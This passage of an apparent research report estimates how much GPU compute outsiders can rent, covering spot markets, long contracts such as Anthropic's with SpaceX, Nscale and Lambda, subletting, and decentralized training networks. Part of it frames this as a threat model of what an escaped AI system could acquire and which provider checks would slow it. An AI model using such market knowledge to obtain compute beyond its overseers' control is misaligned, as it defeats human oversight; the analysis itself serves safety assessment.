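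Counting public offers can't replace this calculation. The price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* showed 82 listings on 3 December. A listing may be a single machine on a marketplace, or a type of server on a large cloud, which may have thousands of them or none free. Counting each listing as one eight-GPU server gives 656 GPUs, which is neither a reliable minimum nor a reliable maximum. Different trackers may also list the same machine, so adding their totals would count it twice.

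The number of free GPUs depends on utilization. If short-term customers are using 95 percent of the neocloud's 1,750 GPUs, about 88 are free, or 11 servers. At 99 percent, two servers are free, and a researcher who checked an hour later might find none. The most direct test is to request servers from many providers at different times and record how many requests succeed. Marketplace data can also help because it often shows which machines are free, but it covers only the owners who use marketplaces.

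Free servers may also be in different buildings, or on parts of a network that other customers are using. In this example, the largest linked group is five servers, or 40 GPUs. A booking system's published limit on short reservations gives a ceiling for the number of GPUs that can be rented through it, but a cluster of that size may not be free this week.

When SemiAnalysis searched for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers had sold out, which allows a very rough estimate for the whole market. If half of the 34 providers that advertised H100s in October could each have supplied 64, the total would be about 1,100. The true number in early 2026 could easily have been a few hundred or several thousand, because the providers with spare GPUs may have had fewer than 64 or many more. The estimate of 1,100 is only slightly more than the 870 H100e in the smallest internal grant considered earlier,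 and it includes no single cluster larger than 64 GPUs.

### How a large order moves the price

A buyer rents the cheapest available GPUs first and then has to pay more for the rest, so dividing a budget by the list price overstates how many GPUs it can rent. Suppose a buyer has $1 million to spend over 30 days, and 64 H100s are available at the list price of $2.74 an hour, another 128 at $3.53, and any more at $4.50. The first two groups cost about $452,000, and the remaining $548,000 rents another 169. The buyer gets 361 GPUs at an average of $3.85 an hour. Dividing the budget by the list price gives 507, which is 40 percent too high.

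A very large order can raise the price for everyone, because the extra GPUs have to come from new supply or from customers who give theirs up. Economists describe both responses with elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for each 1 percent change in price:

percentage price rise ≈ order as a percentage of the market ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Both elasticities are probably low in the short run. New clusters take months to build, and SemiAnalysis describes current demand as relatively inelastic because customers gain far more from AI tools than they pay for them. Nobody has measured either elasticity well, so the following figures assume they add up to 0.5. An order for a tenth of the market would then raise the price by 20 percent.

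If *q* is the share of the market that the buyer ends up renting, and *b* is the share that the same budget would rent at the old price, then:

q × (1 + 2q) = b

A budget that looks large enough to rent 10 percent of the market is enough for only 8.5 percent. One that looks large enough for half is enough for 31 percent, and one that looks large enough for all of it is enough for 50 percent. The approximation is less reliable for such large orders, but these budgets would clearly rent less than they appear to.

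The relevant market is the pool of GPUs that providers could release or other customers could give up at short notice, which is much smaller than the world's total compute. Renting a few dozen GPUs hardly affects this pool, but an order for thousands might, especially if the buyer needs them all in one cluster.

### Anthropic's short-term purchases

Frontier labs compete with outsiders for short-term capacity. Anthropic bought $5 billion of it in the third quarter, according to the amended filing quoted by Rijo, and The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report, confirms the figure. Anthropic describes this compute as "under short-term commitments", which could include much larger and longer deals than hourly rentals.

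The purchases raised Anthropic's compute spending relative to its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Total compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion between the two quarters, less than the $5.0 billion of short-term compute, so Anthropic had probably started buying some short-term compute before July.

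SpaceX is probably the main seller. Its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes a contract with Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which either side could end on 90 days' notice. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, citing the same prospectus, reports that the contract covers about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion in the third quarter, but SpaceX received $5.03 billion from Customer B, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. SpaceX says it signed further cloud contracts during the quarter, which could account for the difference.

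Dividing $1.25 billion by 325,000 GPUs and 730 hours gives $5.27 per GPU-hour. If the contract includes all of Colossus 1 and the remaining GPUs are GB200s, the total is about 516,000 H100e at about $3.30 per H100e-hour. That is less than the roughly $4.50 implied by Google's deal with SpaceX. If Anthropic paid $3.30 for all its short-term capacity, $5 billion would have bought about 680,000 H100e for the quarter, compared with the 500,000 estimated earlier from Google's price.

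Anthropic seems to have paid about 30 percent more than the published market rate. At Silicon Data's August prices of nearly $3 an hour for an H100 and about $5.65 for a B200, the same mix of older and newer chips would have cost about $950 million a month. The higher price fits the idea that a huge order costs more per GPU. The comparison is crude, because the contract also includes storage and networking, and few sellers could have offered so many GPUs together.

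SpaceX had this capacity to rent out because it wasn't using it well. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX presents the deal in its prospectus as a way to earn money from unused compute. It rented out the whole site within months of the search in which SemiAnalysis struggled to find 64 GPUs. A survey of public listings before May would have missed the more than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1.

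SpaceX may soon have more compute to rent out. *Anthropic要跑？*, an article from the Chinese outlet 钛媒体, argued on 30 November that the company was buying compute much faster than it needed and was looking for large tenants. The article cites the bank Nomura's estimate that 20 to 40 percent of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 Blackwell GPUs each, will go to Elon Musk's companies next year.

Most outsiders couldn't rent from SpaceX on these terms. The short-term market is split between small customers, who may struggle to find a few servers, and a handful of buyers who can take an entire data centre for over $1 billion a month. Some capacity does pass from the large buyers to the small ones, since SemiAnalysis has heard of renters subletting parts of their clusters. Even a buyer with billions to spend may be refused capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply all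 that Anthropic wants, partly because they increasingly see it as a competitor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*.

Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, but its use of SpaceX's compute is still growing. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that payments could reach about $3.1 billion a month from December, which would rent 0.9 to 1.3 million H100e at $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour. Under the later terms, either side can give 90 days' notice once initial periods end in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could leave one contract by early April and the other by the end of May. If it left both and no other lab took over the capacity, SpaceX would have to find new tenants for more GPUs than the whole short-term market seemed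 to have free in early 2026.

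## Counting capacity that can be reserved by long contract

Most rented GPUs never reach the short-term market because a customer has already reserved them for months or years. The largest contracts cover chips that the provider hasn't bought yet, in buildings that may not be built yet, so a buyer needs money, good credit and time to wait.

### How a long contract works

Under a take-or-pay contract, a company that commits to $100 million a year and uses only $70 million of capacity still pays the other $30 million. Anthropic has terms like these with Google and Amazon. About 80 percent of Anthropic's $518 billion in commitments as of September 2026 was non-cancellable or owed regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

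Zacks' *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) reports that over 90 percent of the contract value Nebius signed in the third quarter included some prepayment. Those prepayments covered more than the capital cost of the capacity, compared with 50 to 60 percent of it a quarter earlier. Nebius expects revenue from comparable contracts of one to three years to repay that cost in 19 months, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026).

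If the two figures describe similar contracts, a customer signing for three years pays at least 19 of the 36 months' rent, or 53 percent, in advance. The number of H100s it can reserve is then limited by its cash:

H100s reserved = cash ÷ (share prepaid × years × 8,760 × hourly price)

A company with $10 million in cash could reserve about 300 H100s for three years at $2.35 per GPU-hour if it convinced Nebius that it could pay the remaining $9 million later.

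The contract sets delivery dates, and the customer usually starts paying as the capacity arrives, apart from any prepayment. Deliveries often run late. Some of the data-centre space Nebius is leasing from other companies, including later phases of a New Jersey project, has slipped to the first half of 2027. Customers can generally cancel only if the provider misses its delivery targets or commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

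Lenders to neoclouds want long contracts because the GPUs cost a great deal before they earn anything. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said that committed demand gives lenders "something concrete to lend against". Repayment then depends largely on the customer's ability to pay, so a neocloud can borrow more cheaply against a contract with Microsoft than against one with a start-up. Nebius's founder told shareholders in a 2025 letter that the creditworthiness of its largest customers would help it get loans on attractive terms, according to Techzine's *Nebius hits 355 percent growth and signs AI deal with Meta*.

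Anthropic depends heavily on this arrangement. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Other companies borrow to build the capacity, and they can do so because Anthropic has promised to pay for it.

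Some lenders want more than Anthropic's promise to pay. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026) describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion. A start-up is unlikely to find a supplier willing to take that risk.

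### How much neocloud capacity is already under contract

CoreWeave and Nebius both report how much revenue customers have committed for services not yet delivered. CoreWeave calls this revenue backlog, and Nebius calls a similar measure remaining performance obligations. Both companies published third-quarter results in November (CoreWeave, 2026; Nebius, 2026).

| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
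| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | $0.98 billion |
| Contracted revenue not yet earned | $132.5 billion | $38.7 billion |
| Annualized revenue | $20–21 billion (expected at year-end) | $6.4 billion |
| Years of annualized revenue under contract | about 6.5 | about 6 |
| Customer prepayments expected | $9 billion within three months | $10 billion in 2026 |

CoreWeave's backlog allows a rough estimate of the share of running GPUs on long contracts, which these results don't report. If customers use up the backlog evenly over five years, they will pay $26.5 billion a year. CoreWeave expects to end 2026 with at least 1.85 GW running, which works out at about $11 million of revenue per megawatt per year. At that rate, the backlog would fill 2.4 GW. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent long contracts at about $16 million per megawatt, which would lower the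 figure to 1.7 GW.

CoreWeave had just over 1.7 GW running in September and had secured 4.6 GW of power in total. Its existing contracts could therefore fill all of its running capacity, or 36 to 52 percent of its planned capacity. Part of the backlog is for sites that haven't opened, so some running GPUs are still available to other customers, but probably not many. In August, CEO Michael Intrator described the company's capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity*, 2026). In November, he said CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was choosing to hold some back (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026).

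Nebius has sold less of its future capacity. Spread over five years, its contracted total of $38.7 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year, or about 62 percent of the $12 to $13 billion of revenue it forecasts for 2027. The true share is probably higher. Nebius says customers have signed more than $12 billion of contracts since the start of July, but the total rose by only $1.2 billion between June and September. Most of the new contracts apparently came after September or don't yet count towards the total.

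A few large customers account for much of this demand. At the start of 2025, one customer made up 85 percent of CoreWeave's backlog. By late 2025 no customer exceeded 35 percent, according to Alpha Spread, and customers with investment-grade credit ratings apparently made up over 60 percent. In 2025, Nebius signed contracts with Microsoft and Meta worth at least $20 billion together, about half of its contracted total a year later.

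### Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, Lambda and Nscale

Anthropic's prospectus gives the most detailed public account of how a lab reserves compute. The company's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Three of its Nvidia GPU contracts are with sellers other than the big cloud providers. The table uses the terms that Tom's Hardware took from the filing.

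| Seller | Price | Capacity | When it arrives | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 0.9–1.3 million H100e (estimated) | In full by December 2026 | Either side on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | At least 440,000 H100e for the largest part (estimated) | Once the Texas site is built | Either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure its lease in time |
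| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | 460 MW, or at least 560,000 H100e (estimated) | From late 2027 | Anthropic, if Nscale misses delivery or availability targets or commits a serious breach |

The SpaceXAI estimate is based on its price. The Nscale estimate assumes 1,210 H100e per megawatt, as with GB200s, but Nscale will install Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which should provide more. CoreWeave says its first customer on Vera Rubin racks generated text 4.8 times as fast as on GB200 racks, although that is a seller's figure for one customer and doesn't measure peak speed. For Lambda, $34.9 billion would pay for about 360 MW over six years at $16 million per megawatt per year.

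Buyers who wait for delivery pay much less. At 1,210 H100e per megawatt, $16 million per megawatt a year is $1.51 per H100e-hour, and the true price is probably lower because Vera Rubin is more efficient. Nebius's latest contracts, many of them shorter, bring in over $25 million per megawatt a year, or about $2.36 per H100e-hour on the same assumption. SpaceX, which could deliver within weeks, seems to charge $3.30 to $4.50 per H100e-hour.

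#### SpaceXAI

The SpaceXAI contracts provide the most compute soonest, but neither side has promised much beyond mid-2027. If the initial periods run to the end of January and March, as Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) assumes, the contracts could end in late April and late June. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, the seven months from December to June would cost $21.7 billion, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion ceiling. Elon Musk described the original deal in May as "a 180-day lease", in a post quoted by Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* (2026).

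In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated online, claiming that the contracts would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Customer B, apparently Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), so SpaceX would lose a lot of income if Anthropic left. SpaceX, which trains a rival model, could just as easily take back around a million H100e from Anthropic at three months' notice.

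#### Nscale

Anthropic's contract with Nscale covers the first of three buildings planned for the Monarch campus in West Virginia. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report* describes a six-year term starting in late 2027. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the site in March 2026 but withdrew in the summer, and Anthropic took its place.

The contract should appeal to lenders. The whole 1.35 GW campus and its power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. If costs are proportional to power, Anthropic's part will cost about $24 billion. Anthropic will pay around $7.4 billion a year, which would cover that cost in a little over three years, before interest and running costs. Yet on 19 November, the analyst Nick Patience wrote that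 Nscale still hadn't found the financing it needed. Lenders also have to trust Nscale to finish construction, because Anthropic pays only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted.

#### Lambda

Anthropic's deal to rent GPUs from Lambda depends on two other companies. Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company, is building the data centre in Nueces County, Texas. Nvidia holds the lease, sells Lambda the chips and owns part of Lambda, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic’s $35 billion Lambda Deal*. Lambda was discussing a valuation of $12 billion or more when it signed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*, so the contract was worth nearly three times as much as the company. Lambda would find it hard to finance the project without Nvidia's backing.

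According to Patience, Lambda missed the deadline for securing its lease, which allows Anthropic to end the $34.9 billion contract. The three contracts total $206 billion, and this leaves roughly $73 billion that neither side can simply cancel. Of that $73 billion, $44.6 billion depends on Nscale finding the money to build.

#### The cost of waiting

The market research firm IDC (2026) argued in May that the wider market for Nvidia capacity didn't fully meet the needs of the largest labs, citing Anthropic's decision to turn to SpaceXAI instead of a neocloud. Neoclouds have since promised Anthropic capacity on that scale but haven't built it yet.

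A buyer also falls behind while waiting for delivery, because the labs' research compute keeps growing. If the buyer signs in September 2026 and receives its chips 15 months later, a lab whose research compute triples every year will have about four times as much by then. Relative to the lab's compute, the order will be about a quarter as large as it would have been on the day the buyer signed.

### What buyers other than frontier labs have reserved

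Start-ups and ordinary companies reserve GPUs from the same providers. CoreWeave's customers include the trading firm Jane Street, the AI companies Cohere and Perplexity, the design company Canva and the newsletter platform Substack. Nebius has signed multi-year agreements with the software companies Databricks, Datadog and Snowflake. Some of these customers get new chips early, as the coding-agent start-up Cognition did with CoreWeave's first Vera Rubin racks. But neither CoreWeave nor Nebius gave the size of these contracts in its third-quarter results.

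Contracts at Fluidstack, another neocloud, give a better indication of scale. Those for dedicated capacity average over $100 million, compared with about $340,000 for deals on its marketplace for spare GPUs, according to Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers*. At $2.35 an hour, $100 million pays for about 1,600 H100s for three years, while $340,000 pays for 16 H100s for one year. A few very large customers may well raise the dedicated-contract average, so a typical company with its own contract probably has fewer than 1,600 H100s. Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth about 450 times Fluidstack's average for dedicated capacity.

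Some buyers that aren't frontier labs do buy compute on a lab's scale, but they are among the richest companies in the world. Besides Microsoft's contract with Nebius, Nvidia has committed $6.3 billion under an agreement that runs until 2032 to take CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't rent (Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*). The start-up Reflection AI also rents from SpaceX, though less than Google does. A well-funded start-up can evidently rent from the same sellers as a lab, but most companies couldn't commit billions of dollars for years without a wealthy backer.

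Financing for smaller buyers has both improved and worsened. In the third quarter, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan facility, its first designed for shorter customer contracts. The facility could help companies that can't commit for five years, but it equals only about 7 percent of what CoreWeave plans to invest in 2026. Meanwhile, investors have become more wary. According to Patience, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield around 15 percent, and Nvidia now says its support for neoclouds will be "disciplined and selective". Neoclouds that pay more to borrow will probably ask for larger prepayments or prefer customers with stronger credit.

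An escaped AI system would presumably find these contracts much harder to get than an hourly rental. A provider would want company accounts, a credit history and a large advance payment. The system would probably have to act through an established company, whose staff would have months to notice what was happening before any chips arrived.

### Subletting and resale

A company that has reserved more GPUs than it needs can sometimes sublet the extra ones. It usually needs the provider's permission, and it still owes the provider the full price if the subtenant doesn't pay. Subletting is attractive under take-or-pay terms because idle GPUs cost as much as busy ones. Suppose a company has reserved 1,024 H100s at $2.35 per GPU-hour and needs only 800. The other 224 cost it about $384,000 a month. If it sublets them at $2.95, it makes a profit, and even at $1.50 it recovers 64 percent of their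 cost.

Companies seem most likely to have spare GPUs to sublet when demand is weak and prices are low. Subletting pays better during a shortage, but fewer companies can spare the chips. When contracts expire, providers can rent out the same GPUs again, recently at higher prices. CoreWeave told investors that rental prices for older Nvidia chips, including H100s, rose 30 to 50 percent in the third quarter.

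Owners with spare chips, such as SpaceX, can add to the market in the same way. But Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said that Google's TPUs are riskier to re-lease than Nvidia GPUs because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News. TPUs are the largest item in Anthropic's commitments, so a typical outsider would have little use for much of its capacity even if Anthropic no longer needed it.

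A small amount of subletting could greatly increase the supply of short-term compute. CoreWeave's 1.7 GW supports about 1.6 million H100e at the late-2025 mix of Nvidia chips. If its customers sublet 1 percent of that, they would add 16,000 H100e to the short-term market, nearly 15 times the roughly 1,100 H100s that the whole market might have had free in early 2026.

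## Counting usable GPUs in decentralized networks

Outsiders can also rent GPUs through decentralized networks, which connect independent owners with users and usually pay the owners in cryptocurrency. An owner might be a data-centre operator with spare servers or someone with a gaming computer at home. Some networks advertise hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but the available revenue figures and independent tests suggest customers use far fewer.

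### How the networks match owners with users

On Akash, a user chooses a type of GPU and supplies the software to run on it. Providers bid for the job, and the user accepts a bid and pays until the job stops. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* listed average prices of $2.73 an hour for an H100 and $0.36 for an RTX 4090, a gaming card, on 25 November 2026. Users can pay in dollars by credit card. The network uses the money to buy its own token, AKT, then destroys those tokens and issues credit with a fixed dollar value. The provider later exchanges this credit for new AKT. The aim is to make demand for compute support the token's price, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari.

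Other networks include io.net, which groups GPUs from many owners into clusters, and Render, which concentrates on graphics. Aethir rents out idle GPUs for AI and cloud gaming, and investors can stake its token on those GPUs. But Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in their SemiAnalysis review, *Aethir*, that buyers had to fill in a form to purchase GPU time. Bittensor consists of separate "subnets" that each reward people for a particular task, such as helping to train a model.

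### Checking that a chip exists

A GPU's reported name is weak evidence of what the hardware is, because the machine's owner can change what its software reports. A better test is to send the GPU a demanding calculation and see whether the answer comes back in time.

io.net had serious trouble with false reports in April 2024. It was about to give tokens to people who had connected GPUs, so they had a reason to invent some. Its chief executive at the time, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Some people used virtual GPUs, and others exploited leaked user IDs to make fake machines appear on io.net's public list (Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*). After a security update, active connections fell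 from 600,000 to 10,000, as ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024) reports. The lower number left out some real GPUs whose owners hadn't yet restarted their software. io.net also began sending heavy workloads to catch fakes, according to IO Content Hub's *Token and Reward Related News*.

Akash Network has had a verification problem too. In 2026 it acknowledged that users had "no trustworthy, on-chain signal for provider quality or authenticity" and described a new system for verifying providers.

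Templar, a Bittensor subnet that trains language models, checks contributors' training updates rather than their hardware. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a validator applies a contributor's update to the model and measures whether this reduces the model's errors on a small sample of data. The validator also compares the improvement on the contributor's assigned data with the improvement on other data. A contributor who copied someone else's update would probably fail that comparison. These checks can show that someone did useful training, but not how many GPUs it took.

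Adding a decentralized network's GPUs to those of ordinary cloud companies could count the same chips twice, even if the GPUs are real. SemiAnalysis rented two machines through GPU.net, another decentralized marketplace, and traced them to NexGen Cloud's data centre in Montreal and Sharon AI's in Melbourne.

### Claimed GPUs and GPUs in use

Revenue helps check claims about a network's GPUs. Dividing average hourly revenue by $2.35, the hourly price of renting an H100, gives the number of H100s that customers could have rented continuously for the same money.

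| Network | GPUs claimed | GPUs counted | GPUs in use | Revenue | H100s the revenue would rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash | over 1,000 (2025) | 334 (early 2026) | 84 | $253,250 in one quarter | about 50 |
| io.net | 100,000 to 300,000 | unknown | unknown | over $20 million a year (reported, 2025) | about 970 |
| Livepeer | unknown | unknown | unknown | $257,300 in one quarter | about 51 |

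Akash is the best documented of the decentralized networks. Its *Provider Incentive Pilot 3* lists the GPUs it was subsidizing in September 2025: 88 H200s, 456 H100s, 160 A100s and 104 RTX 4090s. The A100 and the RTX 4090 each have about a third of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, so these 808 GPUs come to about 630 H100 equivalents (H100e). The RTX 4090s, which are consumer cards, contribute only about 35 of those.

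Those subsidies cost $10.3 million, about twice the total that customers had spent on Akash by early 2026, when it passed $5 million (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). The contracts averaged 9 to 12 months. In the first quarter of 2026, the network's average capacity fell 57.5 percent to 334 GPUs, probably because many of those contracts had ended. Only 84 of the GPUs, or 25 percent, were in use. (TokenPost gives 33.7 percent, apparently by dividing the GPUs in use by the idle ones.) If the 334 GPUs had the same mix of models as the subsidized ones, they amounted to about 260 H100e.

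Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) reports that daily revenue rose from $2,297 in February to $4,950 in May, enough to rent about 88 H100s. Utilization of the subsidized GPUs rose from 59 to 72 percent. IndieBuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) cites Akash data from 23 June showing 249 GPUs, 119 of them active.

The other 130 GPUs weren't necessarily available to rent. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Akash Network* that they couldn't get a single H100 or H200 when they tried the service. They then requested an RTX 4090 and gave up after several hours without a bid. This was only one test, but it is a reason not to assume that a newcomer can use the GPUs a network lists as idle.

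The GPU counts claimed for io.net are much larger and harder to believe. TXID News reports a claim of over 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, while Rabbit, in *What Is io.net?*, gives over 100,000. Own Your Mind's *io.net*, an anonymous review, puts annualized revenue at more than $20 million in early 2025. Spread over 300,000 GPUs, that is less than one cent per GPU-hour, while a single RTX 4090 on Akash earns 36 cents an hour. Unless revenue has grown enormously since, most of the claimed GPUs are idle or don't exist. If all 300,000 were real and as fast as an RTX 4090, they would equal about 100,000 H100e.

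Livepeer, a network for processing video, is closer to Akash's size. AI inference was its largest source of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026). There seem to be no comparable independent counts for Render, Aethir or Bittensor as a whole.

### Why slow links limit training

Even a large number of verified GPUs would be hard to use for a big training run, because the machines have to exchange results after every step. In the simplest method, each machine holds a copy of the whole model and sends out an update with one number for every weight.

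For a model with 72 billion weights and 32-bit numbers, each update is 2.3 trillion bits, or 288 gigabytes. The time to send it is:

transfer time = size of update ÷ speed of link

A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, sending one update takes 10.7 hours. Each GPU in a large H100 cluster commonly has a link of 400 billion bits a second, which would carry the same update in about six seconds. The eight GPUs in a server can also share the transfer.

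Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that Templar trained over the internet, needed more than 110,000 training steps. Uploading a full update at every step from a home connection would have taken over 130 years. Epoch AI estimates that the whole exchange of updates would take 5,000 years for DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights.

Consumer cards also have too little memory to hold a large model. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, while a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and training needs more. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralized training, divides the model between machines so that no card has to hold all of it. The machines then exchange intermediate results, which Pluralis can compress by up to 100 times. It has trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, and one with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

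### Training with less communication

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the total change. In tests, machines could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cut communication by a factor of 500.

Training becomes less efficient as more machines take part, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Going from one machine to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued to 10,000 machines, the run would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one to reach the same quality. That is a long extrapolation, but a penalty that large would matter a great deal for a network of home computers.

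Templar also made its updates much smaller. For Covenant-72B, the machines exchanged updates every 30 steps. They divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each machine kept most of what it hadn't sent and added it to its next update.

bits sent = 72 billion ÷ 64 × (2 + 12) ≈ 16 billion

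This is 146 times smaller than the full update. Uploading it over a home connection would take 4.4 minutes once every 30 steps, instead of 10.7 hours at every step.

Each machine also has to download every other machine's updates. Lidin and colleagues report that machines paused for an average of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. They assume links limited to 110 million bits a second for uploads and 500 million for downloads. At those speeds, uploading 16 billion bits takes 143 seconds and downloading updates from 19 other machines takes another ten minutes, so the machines would spend only about 62 percent of the time computing. The reported pause would make more sense if the speeds were in megabytes a second, which is eight times as fast.

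### The largest decentralized runs

A standard approximation for the operations in a training run is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
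| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, but Llama 2 did better on several other tests. Their training data also differed, so the comparison is a weak test of the training method. Still, Templar evidently produced a working model of respectable size.

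Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but each participant was expected to provide at least eight B200s, which cost about $76 an hour at the implied rental price in late November. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and an average of 16.9 contributed to each update. At eight B200s each, that is about 135 B200s at a time, or 310 H100e. INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 H100s.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest decentralized runs up to the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as many operations as xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4. Covenant-72B used less than twice as many as Consilience, so it hardly narrowed the gap. An AI system granted 1 percent of OpenAI's research compute, or 8,700 H100e, could perform as many operations as Covenant-72B used in about 38 hours, running at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak.

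Epoch AI also estimates that Templar's network runs at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, a frontier data centre. But the details in *Covenant-72B* imply a much lower speed. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round, which gives around 7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for 16.9 participants. At that speed, the network would be more than 4,000 times slower than Fairwater. Epoch AI's figure may be higher because it uses the chips' theoretical speed or includes machines whose work didn't go into the model.

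Other experiments don't clearly change this conclusion. *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over 1 Gbps links, but this seems to have been a test of the method rather than a run open to outsiders. Prime Intellect trained its later model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster.

### How much larger such training could become

Decentralized training has grown quickly from a tiny base. The training compute of the largest projects grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the technical problems are probably solvable but doubts that these projects can gather enough chips this decade.

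It considers two large networks as a guide to what might be possible. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. A training network that fast could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough for a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners have about $30 billion of equipment, and a similar investment in AI chips would buy roughly a gigawatt of computing capacity. That could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for a frontier model at the end of 2025.

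The Bitcoin comparison seems much too generous for today's compute networks. Miners invest because they expect to earn new bitcoins, whereas Akash's customers were spending about $1 million a year in early 2026. Even matching Folding@home's peak would require about 35 times the computing speed that Covenant-72B's published details imply.

Better methods for training over slow connections wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap, because large companies can use them too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10 GW training run across a dozen large sites, all linked by one developer.

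### Work that suits scattered chips

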